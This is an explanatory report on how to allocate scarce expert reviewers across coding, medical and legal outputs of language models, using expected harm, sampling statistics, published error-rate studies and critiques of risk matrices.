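# Allocating Human Reviewers Across Domains with Different Harms in Language Model Evaluation

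## The allocation problem and the three purposes of review

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or instruction. The same model may correct code, answer a question about symptoms and explain a contract clause. Some of its answers are wrong, so organisations that build, buy or regulate such models pay qualified reviewers to find the errors and judge how serious they are. Reviewer allocation is the problem of dividing those reviewers, or the budget for them, among fields that differ in the number of answers, the share that are wrong, the harm an error does and the price of a review.

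### Why reviewers are scarce

Models produce answers far faster than experts can read them. More than 5% of messages to ChatGPT concern healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and that comes to billions of messages a week. By comparison, 29 board-certified physicians made 12,747 annotations to cover 1,100 items for *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of how often models give harmful clinical advice. Expert review is also expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of automated judges (models that grade another model's answers), cites a price of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist, and some labelling tasks take several hours.

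The best evidence of what happens when output outgrows its reviewers comes from coding. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had called in June 2025 for a doubling of output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reads before they go in. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed near half. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure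 misses defects nobody has noticed yet.

This is one unusually keen company, but a count across 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows a similar trend. By June 2026, the rate of comments on pull requests had dropped to 36% of its early-2024 level where developers had used AI, and to 46% where they had not. Pull requests with traces of AI were also less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Reviewers seem to be paying less attention to all code, including code written without AI.

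*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review exists in name only once material keeps arriving faster than reviewers can read it, and proposes limiting how much comes in. An organisation that will not turn users away must instead choose which material to read.

Reviewers have to be allocated across several fields because a general-purpose model is used in several fields. *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on paid work, covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, or 30 for each, and relies mainly on human experts who compare pieces of work side by side. An equal split suits a test meant to represent occupations, but it is hard to defend when an error in one field harms a patient and an error in another takes ten minutes to debug. Evaluators can move money between fields to reflect this difference, but they mostly can't move reviewers, since a contract lawyer isn't qualified to judge a drug dose. On how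 to move the money, Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, finds very little guidance on how much human oversight to keep when validating benchmarks, and He and colleagues list the allocation of scarce human attention among the open questions.

### Terms and an invented example

A domain is a field of use, such as coding, medicine or law, that needs its own kind of reviewer. A reviewer is a person who judges whether a model's answer is wrong and how serious the error is. Volume is the number of answers the model gives in a domain over a stated period, and the error rate is the share of those answers that contain an error. Some studies count errors per case, claim or file instead of per answer, and rates with different units cannot be compared directly.

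Severity describes how much harm one error could do, on whatever scale the domain itself uses. A hospital's scale and a software team's scale have nothing in common, so comparison needs a harm weight: a number that puts one error's severity on a scale common to all domains. The review budget is the money or reviewer hours available for a period. From these quantities follows the one that matters most:

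Expected harm = volume × error rate × harm weight

The expected-harm formula is similar to two published definitions of risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Expected harm also includes volume, because an error that is rare per answer can still happen every day in a busy service.

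A hypothetical company has $100,000 a month to spend on review, and its model works in three domains. All the figures below are invented for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of how real models perform.

| Domain (invented) | Answers a month | Error rate | Harm weight | Price per review | Wrong answers | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60,000 | 20% | 1 | $40 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
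| Medicine | 10,000 | 4% | 50 | $100 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Law | 30,000 | 10% | 10 | $80 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

A harm weight of 50 means that the average medical error does as much harm as 50 average coding errors. The 400 wrong medical answers therefore do 20,000 units of harm a month, more than the 12,000 units from the 12,000 wrong coding answers. The 3,000 wrong legal answers add 30,000 units, for a monthly total of 62,000.

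Reading everything in this example would cost $5.8 million, and the budget is $100,000. The invented prices may also be too low, since $100 would buy only 12 minutes of the $500-an-hour oncologist's time. The example also simplifies the problem by giving every error in a domain the same weight, although real coding errors range from a misnamed variable to a security hole. It assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the company already knows its error rates, which a real company would have to estimate from a pilot, a small first round of reviews.

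### Four simple rules

A manager might split the budget in proportion to a single column of the table: traffic, error rate, severity or expected harm. Traffic is the obvious choice because it can be measured without any reviewing. Error rate sounds more responsible, and severity even more so. For the invented example, the rounded allocations and the number of reviews each would buy are as follows.

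| Split in proportion to | Coding | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | $60,000 (1,500 reviews) | $10,000 (100) | $30,000 (375) |
| Error rate | $58,800 (1,471) | $11,800 (118) | $29,400 (368) |
| Severity, as harm weight | $1,600 (41) | $82,000 (820) | $16,400 (205) |
| Expected harm | $19,400 (484) | $32,300 (323) | $48,400 (605) |

Coding ranks first by traffic and by error rate, medicine by severity, and law by expected harm. The choice of measure can change medicine's allocation from 100 reviews to 820, and coding's from 1,500 to 41.

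Allocating by traffic and allocating by error rate give nearly the same result, but only because coding happens to have both the most answers and the most frequent errors. Both methods ignore how much harm an error does. Allocating by severity ignores how often errors occur, so medicine would get the same 82% of the money even if the model gave only ten medical answers a month. Allocating by expected harm accounts for both frequency and severity, and is closest to NIST's advice to prioritise resources by assessed risk and potential impact.

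Law's first place, however, depends on uncertain inputs. Medicine would also reach 30,000 units if its error rate were 6% instead of 4%, or if its harm weight were 75 instead of 50. A small pilot could easily miss the difference between 4% and 6%, and a harm weight is partly a judgement about values, so a company that relies on expected harm needs to know how reliable its inputs are.

### What the reviews are for

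The best split of reviewers across domains depends on whether the company wants to measure how much harm the system does, decide whether to release it in a domain, or catch wrong answers before users see them. Expected harm shows which domains are likely to produce the most harm, but not what a review there would achieve. If the company already knew its legal error rate exactly, another thousand legal reviews would not improve its estimate of total harm, but each could still stop a bad answer from reaching a client.

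To measure harm, reviewers read a random sample of answers, and the company estimates the total from what they find. Users may have read those answers weeks earlier, so the reviews don't protect them. For this purpose, more reviews should go to domains where answers are numerous and differ widely in the harm they do, because those domains add most to the uncertainty about the total. How the reviews are divided can considerably affect the accuracy of the estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes an experiment that used 200 human labels to estimate a model's accuracy on a benchmark. The answers were sorted by the model's confidence into strata, groups that were sampled separately. Sampling equally from each stratum gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while sampling in proportion to each stratum's size gave 2.46 with the same number of labels.

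A release decision is a yes or a no, like the decision to accept or reject a lot of factory goods. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, and testing none could have led to disaster on the battlefield. So the inspector tests a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole lot. NIST says the main purpose is to make this decision, "not to estimate the quality of the lot". A release decision needs enough reviews in each domain to test that domain against its own safety limit, because a good result in coding cannot make up for a bad one in medicine. A small domain may therefore need as many reviews as a busy one, or more. The EU AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission page, separate this task from later measurement. Testing data are used to confirm a system's performance before it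 goes on the market, while post-market monitoring collects experience from its use.

To catch wrong answers, a reviewer reads individual answers before users do and corrects them or holds them back. Any wrong answer that nobody reviews reaches the user unchanged, so reviews should go where each one prevents the most harm for the time it takes. The most suspicious answer may not be the best one to review. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that a reviewer may use limited time on a highly suspicious answer that the available evidence cannot repair, and so miss a less suspicious one with a wrong number that could be fixed by a quick look at the source. Their evidence comes from a benchmark with planted errors, not from reviewers at work. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, likewise argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach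 reviewers as well as on reviewers' competence, though it did not test how well reviewers performed.

This kind of review also matters legally. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output, not merely be present. A reviewer whose queue is far too long may have that legal power but little chance to use it. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, these duties now start on 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026.

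One review can both catch errors and measure how common they are, but it does not always do both well. If reviewers read only answers that a filter has flagged and find half of them wrong, the company has caught many errors but still does not know its overall error rate, because flagged answers do not represent the rest. A random sample allows the company to estimate that rate, but reviewers spend most of their time on answers that were fine.

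### Mean, variance and confidence interval

Measurement and release decisions both rest on samples, and samples mislead by chance. Three ideas from statistics describe by how much.

The mean is the average harm per answer. In the invented example, 4 of 100 typical medical answers are wrong and do 50 units of harm each, and the other 96 do none. The total is 200 units, so the mean is 2 units. In law the mean is 1, and in coding it is 0.2.

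Variance is the average squared distance of individual answers from their mean. The 4 wrong medical answers lie 48 units above the mean and the 96 right ones lie 2 units below it, which gives a variance of 96. The same calculation gives 0.16 for coding. Almost all medical answers are harmless and a few are very bad, so a sample's average depends heavily on how many of the bad ones it happens to include.

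A confidence interval is a range around an estimate. If we drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval's width depends on the variance of single ratings and the number of reviews. For human ratings, Kim gives the variance of a sample's mean as the variance of single ratings divided by the number of ratings. The square root of the mean's variance is the standard error, and the 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

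With 100 medical reviews, the standard error is the square root of 96/100, or about 0.98. If the sample mean equaled the true mean of 2, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 3.9 units of harm per answer. Over the month's 10,000 medical answers, that is a range from under 1,000 units to about 39,000. Splitting reviews by traffic would give medicine exactly 100 reviews, so the invented company could not tell whether medicine was the least harmful of its three domains or the most. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many reviews. The method is also rough with only about four errors in the sample, and it would wrongly give an interval of zero width if the sample had none, so rare errors need other methods.

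## What is known about use and errors in coding, medicine and law

The invented company's volumes and error rates were given. A real company has to find its error rates, and published research is the obvious place to start. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report plenty of percentages for all three domains, but hardly any can go straight into the expected-harm formula because the studies count different things, such as medical cases, legal citations or programs.

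### Volume

Most public figures on use count people, but volume is the number of answers. *First, do NOHARM* cites an American Medical Association survey finding that 66% of American physicians use language models. It also cites an estimate from OpenEvidence, which makes a clinical AI tool, that more than 100 million Americans received care in 2025 from a physician who had used such a tool. Neither figure measures volume, because a physician who asked one question all year counts the same as one who asks twenty a day. OpenAI's figure that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare is closer to what an evaluator needs, but it describes one general chatbot, whose users may ask quite different questions from those a hospital's staff would ask.

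*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys from Czechia, the United Kingdom and California suggesting that ordinary people increasingly use chatbots for legal information. Court records show only the errors that somebody caught. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that by October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Of these matters, 1,264 date from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined. The rise could come from more use, more errors per document or more watchful judges. The tracker doesn't count filings without hallucinations, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

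Developers' work is better recorded. Every proposed change to shared code carries a date and a name, so He and colleagues could count the changes at one company. Figures that cover more than one company are weaker. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) mentions that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had 1.8 million paid subscribers by 2024, but that number is old and is again a count of people.

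None of this matters much to a company that keeps logs, because it can count its own answers, but sorting them by domain is harder. For example, a user who asks whether an employer may demand a medical certificate is asking a legal question. A program that sorts by looking for medical words will send it to a medical reviewer and overstate the number of medical questions.

### Medicine

NOHARM provides the fullest recent evidence on medical errors. It started from 4,356 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care sent electronically to specialists in 2023 and 2024. Physicians picked out cases with enough detail and clinical significance, altered them so that nobody could identify the patients, and passed them to specialists for approval. The final set has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. For each case, the specialists also chose ten altered versions with new details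 that should not change the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, bringing the total to 1,100 tasks.

The team then listed 4,249 plausible actions a doctor might take across the cases, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians from the panel of 29 rated each action for its benefit and possible harm, which accounts for the 12,747 annotations. An automated judge compared each model's written advice with the list and agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. A model could err by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one. The researchers called an error severe only when all three physicians rated it severe.

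The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. The researchers also scored a doctor who does nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst model. Because the rate differs more than eightfold between the best and worst systems, a company needs the rate for the specific system it runs, and probably a new measurement after each upgrade.

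Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a reviewer who only checks that each sentence is true will miss most of them. To notice that an answer should have mentioned a blood test, the reviewer has to know what a complete answer looks like, which takes more skill and time. The share of omissions may be somewhat too high, because the automated judge often scored an action as missing when the advice implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor.

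Whether an omission in a model's answer hurts anyone depends on the reader. In a randomised study within the same project, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat assistant running on GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They did better with AI than without it, but still worse than many of the models working alone. They often left out good recommendations from the assistant. If they had adopted all of those recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than the assistant's advice, which suggests that the doctors and the model missed different things. Because a doctor may add what the model omitted or drop what it got right, the error rate of a model's answers is not the rate at which patients receive bad advice.

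The 1,100 tasks also hold less information than their number suggests. The eleven versions of a case resemble one another, and the researchers report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same case. The usual rule for clustered samples, with ten further versions of each original case, is:

Effective number of independent cases = 1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × correlation)

This gives about 183 cases at a correlation of 0.5 and about 116 at 0.85. A severe-error rate of 2.9% would then rest on the equivalent of three to five independent cases. The researchers allow for this by resampling whole cases when they calculate confidence intervals. A company planning its own review would learn far more about an error rate from fifty different questions than from five questions in ten wordings each.

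Finally, a primary care doctor could not settle these questions alone. The researchers describe them as generally low in urgency but perplexing, and they warn against reading the scores as rates of real clinical events. The rate would probably be different, and quite possibly lower, for a service whose users mostly ask whether they can take ibuprofen with food.

### Law

Deciding what counts as one error is a problem for legal answers but mostly not for medical cases. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The eight systems paired each of two search methods with each of four language models. Das and colleagues put 317 questions to each system: 149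 in English on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. Software split every answer into claims, or single factual statements, and looked for support for each one.

The best system combined keyword search with GPT-5. It made at least one unsupported claim in 20.1% of its GDPR answers, tying with two other systems, and in 8.3% of its civil code answers. The worst rates were 48.3% for GDPR answers and 45.8% for civil code answers.

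The 20.1% is the share of the best system's GDPR answers that contained at least one unsupported claim. These answers averaged about 18 claims each, and half of the marked answers had exactly one unsupported claim, so the rate can make the answers sound worse than they are. It can also miss errors, because a claim counts as supported if any retrieved passage supports it, even when the claim doesn't belong in the answer. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports that about half of the same system's GDPR claims followed from the reference answer and 1.5% had no support anywhere. Nearly all the rest had support in a retrieved passage but not in the reference answer. Some of those claims may be true but go beyond a short reference answer, and others may apply a real rule to the wrong situation, but the measure does not distinguish between the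 two.

In the hallucination study, Das and colleagues also report a "strict" rate, which counts only claims that contradict the evidence. Their broad rate also counts unsupported claims, so the strict rate should never exceed it, but it does in five of the sixteen combinations of system and legal text. For example, the best system on the civil code has a broad rate of 8.3% and a strict rate of 16.6%. This is probably because the broad rate leaves out any claim that some retrieved passage supports, while the strict rate can still count that claim if it contradicts another passage.

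A bigger problem with the strict rate is that the software is poor at finding contradictions. Das and colleagues had a legal expert label 838 claims by hand for the benchmark paper, and the expert found 31 contradictions. The software found 1 of the 7 contradictions in the GDPR answers and raised about 37 false alarms. It found 8 of the 24 in the civil code answers, with about 25 false alarms. Evaluators should not use the strict rates to allocate reviewers.

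Even the broad rates depend heavily on who writes the questions. GPT-4 wrote the original 317 questions, and a legal expert checked them. When another expert wrote 142 new ones, the system that had done best on the original set made unsupported claims in 22.5% of its GDPR answers and 33.8% of its civil code answers, the latter about four times its earlier rate. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held up, and systems built on GPT models mostly still did better than those built on Llama, a small open model. But GPT-4 with a different search method had the lowest rates on the new questions, 4.2% and 8.5%, while the previous best system tied for second-worst of six on the civil code. A company that used the original set to choose its system or set its legal review budget would have been badly misled.

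The rate also depends on the mix of questions. More than a third of the expert's GDPR questions contained a false premise, compared with about 5% of the original ones. One original question assumed that the GDPR requires companies to file their assessments in a public registry, which it doesn't. The keyword system with GPT-5 had a rate of 30.8% on the expert's false-premise questions, compared with 15.6% on general questions. Real users often have mistaken beliefs about the law, so a company would want to know how common these are among its own users.

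Citations to court cases are easier to check than claims about the law, since a cited case either exists or does not. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 and looked up more than 8,000 citations in two legal databases. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the reference led to a case with a different name. The rate of false citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. A company therefore can't assume that an upgrade will lower its legal error rate, although the study doesn't cover models from 2026. The requests also imitated filings that had already got somebody into trouble, so they don't represent ordinary legal drafting.

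Newer models also created more checking work because they cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Obscure cases take longer to find, and free databases are more likely to lack them. Legal review can therefore cost more even when the error rate does not rise.

An invented case is also the easiest legal error to catch, because a reviewer only has to look it up. When a real authority is cited for a point it does not support, the reviewer has to read it to find the error. This error appears in 933 of the 2,203 matters in the tracker that Demir cites, and Liu and colleagues' rates exclude it. Expensive tools do not remove the problem. In October 2026 a US federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool by Westlaw, a commercial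 legal database, without confirming them.

Demir tested how readily models make this sort of mistake by giving them 5,314 passages from court opinions, each with the description of a cited case's ruling blanked out, and asking them to pick the right ruling from five options. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's inexpensive 2026 models, was right 88.2% of the time. Demir then replaced the right ruling with a wrong one for 1,670 passages and added a sixth option, "none of these". Gemini still picked a ruling 37.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 81.1% of the time. The models ran on low reasoning settings, so these may not be their best results. Still, Gemini's error rate rose from 12% to 38% when no right ruling was available, which is often the case in legal research.

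Ranking models only by their rate of false citations can favor the one that does worse legal work. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in 189 exam answers by three older models. The graduate found that 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws and 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents were false. When the models were given only the questions, 11.7% of GPT-4o's mentions were false, compared with 34.7% for o3, another OpenAI model. Yet law faculty gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 16.2 points out of 100 and o3's 29.8. GPT-4o had mentioned far fewer sources, 103 compared with o3's 681.

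Curran and colleagues asked three models from late 2024 about the same 100 everyday problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and lawyers compared the models' summaries of the law with the actual legal texts. The hallucination rate differed significantly between the cities, so a company with customers in several countries may need more than one legal error rate. An evaluation published in 2025 found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. That figure is still widely cited, including in Demir's paper, but it is best treated as a record of past performance.

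### Coding

Code has the most alarming figure of the three domains. Blain and Noiseux wrote 500 coding requests in which security matters and gave each one to seven models, which produced 3,500 programs. Their software found at least one vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, in 55.8% of the programs. For 1,055 findings, it also produced a mathematical proof with a specific input that triggers the fault. Those findings come from at most 30% of the programs.

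In a typical finding, a program receives a number n and reserves memory for n items. If n is enormous, multiplying it by the item size overflows and wraps round to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. The proof establishes that such an n exists, but not that anyone could feed it to the finished product, because the surrounding code might reject large numbers first. Blain and Noiseux built demonstrations for seven findings of their choice, and six succeeded.

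The 55.8% is an average over five groups of 100 requests, and the groups differ enormously. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. A company's own overall rate depends on how its requests divide among such groups:

Overall error rate = sum of (share of requests × error rate) over all types of request

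If half of a company's requests were about authentication and half about cryptography, the same models would have an overall rate of 34.5%. A company whose users mostly ask for web page layouts can learn very little from the 55.8% figure.

The choice of detector matters even more than the mix. Blain and Noiseux's software flagged 64.8% of 250 programs from an earlier set of 50 requests. Semgrep and Bandit, two common scanners that look for known patterns of bad code, together flagged 7.6% of the same programs, less than an eighth as many. The scanners missed real faults, since they caught only 2 of the 90 that were proven. But Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the software with the higher count, and an independent check by security reviewers would help show how many of its findings matter in practice.

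The study also provides little evidence about the best current models. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, among others, but not stronger ones such as Claude Opus. Blain and Noiseux expect their findings to apply to stronger models but did not test this. They mention a 2022 test of GitHub Copilot in which 40% of suggestions across 89 scenarios contained vulnerabilities, but the two studies' methods differ too much for their results to show a trend. In the set of 50 requests, explicit security instructions lowered the average rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

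Evidence from everyday work looks milder. The share of reversed changes held steady at the company that He and colleagues followed, although that isn't a vulnerability rate. Still, code in a real repository probably has fewer faults than a model's raw output, because it has been through tests, scanners, the developer's own corrections and, for some changes, human review. A company therefore has to decide whether it is reviewing what the model wrote or what its developers kept, and use a fault rate measured on the same kind of code.

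Vulnerabilities are also only one kind of coding error. A secure program can still calculate the wrong tax. The invented company's 20% error rate for coding covers all kinds of mistakes, so a vulnerability rate could not replace it even if the requests and the detector were ideal.

### Rates with different denominators

Even within a single study, the error rate depends on what the evaluator counts. The best legal system made unsupported claims at a rate of 1.5% per claim and 20.1% per GDPR answer. The two figures fit together because its answers were long. If each claim had the same independent chance p of being unsupported, the chance that an answer with n claims contained at least one would be:

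1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1.5% and n at 17.9 claims, this comes to about 24%. The observed 20.1% is a little lower, probably because unsupported claims cluster in some answers and some answers are much shorter than others.

A rate per citation can be misleading because a single false citation in a legal document matters to the client even if the rest are correct. GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% is much lower than NOHARM's 24.6%, but by the formula, it would mean a 49% chance of at least one false citation in a document with ten, if the errors were independent. Under the same assumption, GPT-4o's 1.23% would mean a 12% chance.

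Suppose the company in the invented example kept its volumes and harm weights but took its error rates from the published studies. Coding, at 55.8%, would come to about 33,500 units of expected harm a month. With the lower of the figures above for medicine and law, 2.9% and 8.3%, medicine would come to 14,500 and law to 24,900, so coding would get the most money and medicine the least. With the higher figures, 24.6% and 20.1%, medicine would come to 123,000 and law to 60,300, and the order would reverse. Neither order is meaningful, because the harm weights and the published rates don't cover the same errors. For example, the invented weight of 50 is for an average medical error, while NOHARM counts only cases with a potentially severe error.

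A company can avoid most of this by choosing its unit before the pilot begins. The simplest unit is the whole answer as the user sees it, counted as wrong if it contains at least one error that matters. Reviewers can still record individual claims or citations, as long as they keep those counts in a separate column. The published rates are useful as rough guesses for planning the pilot, but the studies are more useful for showing which errors are easy to overlook, such as omitted advice or real cases cited for the wrong point. The table lists the main rates and what each one counts.

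| Source | Unit | What counts as an error | Inputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First, do NOHARM* | Medical case | Potential for severe harm, including by omission | Specialist consultations chosen for clinical significance | 2.9% to 24.6%, by system |
| Das and colleagues | Legal answer | At least one unsupported claim | GPT-4's questions on the GDPR | 20.1%, best system |
| Das and colleagues | Legal claim | No support in the reference answer or retrieved passages | The same questions | 1.5%, same system |
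| Liu and colleagues | Case citation | No such case, or a case with another name | Requests modelled on filings with invented citations | 1.23% to about 25%, by model |
| Choi and colleagues | Mention of a precedent | False reference or content | Japanese bar exam questions | 66.9%, older models |
| Demir | Question with no right ruling on offer | Picking a ruling anyway | Passages with the right ruling deliberately removed | 37.8% to 81.1%, generative language models of 2026 |
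| Blain and Noiseux | Program | At least one vulnerability, according to their software | Security-critical requests | 55.8%, average of seven models |

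## Putting harms from different domains on one scale

Errors counted in the same unit can still differ in how bad they are. The invented company's harm weights were given, but a real company would have to choose and defend its own. It can start from how doctors, security engineers and lawyers already rate severity.

### Severity within a domain

Medical scales usually rate what happens to the patient. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) uses five classes from the World Health Organization. "None" means the patient has no symptoms and needs no treatment. Mild harm needs minimal intervention at most, such as extra observation. Moderate harm needs more intervention, such as another procedure, or leads to a longer hospital stay or lasting loss of function. Severe harm requires life-saving or other major treatment and shortens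 life or does major lasting damage. The last class is death that the incident probably caused or brought forward.

Lopez and colleagues gave models 61 published medical cases, along with bad suggestions that an inexperienced doctor might make. Clinicians rated 259 such suggestions for the harm they could do. In 14 of 21 model configurations, the models repeated a smaller share of the suggestions as the potential harm increased. GPT-5 with high reasoning repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful ones and 25.9% of the potentially fatal ones. A company should therefore calculate its average harm weight from the errors its model actually makes, because a list of errors it could make would probably contain too many severe ones.

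Security engineers commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score software flaws from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counted as critical. The base score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much data they could read or alter. It does not account for where the software runs, so a flaw gets the same base score on a hobby website as in a hospital's records system. CVSS does not cover coding errors that are not security flaws.

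In law, Curran and colleagues called a model's summary of a law a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects, and a major one if it was worse. Of 900 summaries, 161 were minor hallucinations and 322 were major. One minor hallucination correctly gave California's 21-day limit for returning a tenant's deposit but cited the neighbouring subsection. One major hallucination said that a Sydney court may issue a warrant for a defendant who fails to appear, but cited an unrelated provision. These labels describe how well a summary matches the cited text, so a client could rely on either summary and perhaps come to no harm. A scale of legal harm would have to measure lost claims, money and liberty.

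### Why ranks cannot be multiplied or added

The WHO classes can't be numbered from 0 to 4 and used as weights in the expected-harm formula, because they are on an ordinal scale. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains why calculating with ordinal numbers fails. An ordinal scale, such as school grades, only puts things in order. An interval scale, such as temperature, also has meaningful differences, and a ratio scale, such as weight, has meaningful ratios too. A harm weight has to be on a ratio scale, because 50 must mean 50 times as much harm as 1.

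Suppose a model makes ten errors of rank 2 in one domain and four errors of rank 4 in another. Multiplying the number of errors by their rank gives 20 and 16, so the first domain looks worse. If ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 are instead scored as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, their order stays the same, but the totals become 100 and 4,000, and the second domain looks far worse. We can't tell from the ranks alone which scores are right, because ranks give only the order of severity.

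Many organisations make this mistake with risk matrices, tables that combine a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks. In an IT security example, *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) shows that multiplying the ratings can give the same score to risks that differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

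A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small leak is rated a medium risk because its severity is negligible, while the large one is rated a high risk. Yet the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

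The problem is worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than random guessing. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything under 0.5 counts as low, and the two always add up to 0.9. A hazard at 0.45 on both scales gets a low rating, although the product of its frequency and severity is about 0.20. A hazard with a severity of 0.8 and a frequency of 0.1 gets a medium rating because its severity is high, but its product is only 0.08. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller product than every low one. The invented company's errors follow the same pattern, since its coding errors are the most frequent and the least harmful, and its medical errors are the least frequent and the most harmful.

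*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's criticism on twelve infections that donated blood can carry, using Canadian data. The matrix's low-risk class covered a thousandfold range of risk. The matrix still rated the real infections in roughly the right order, and clear reversals appeared only when the researchers added artificial points from a fitted curve. They would keep risk matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. That seems reasonable for a first sorting of hazards, but to divide a budget, a company needs to know whether one domain does twice as much harm as another or two hundred times as much, and the matrix's categories don't show this.

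### A price in money

Money is the obvious common scale, since companies, insurers and courts already use it. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of error as the amount the organisation running a model would pay to avoid one error. They suggest this price probably exceeds $100 for medical note-taking and may be about $1 for a search tool in an online shop.

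They also work out a price for one diagnostic error from data on malpractice lawsuits in four steps:

- The average payout is $485,348, which they round to $500,000.
- About two thirds of the lawsuits involve a genuine medical error.
- A doctor faces a 7.4% risk of a claim each year, or one claim every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, that is about one claim per 100,000 diagnoses.
- About one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. They base this guess on an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year.

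Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing conditional probabilities, then gives the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit:

Chance of a lawsuit after an error = (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100 = 1/1,500

Price of error = $500,000 × 1/1,500 ≈ $333

Zellinger and Thomson introduce this calculation with an estimate of about $1,000, but the result is $333, and they do not explain the difference. The result would be $1,000 if only one diagnosis in 300 were wrong. Oddly, if the number of lawsuits is fixed, the estimated cost per error falls as doctors make more errors.

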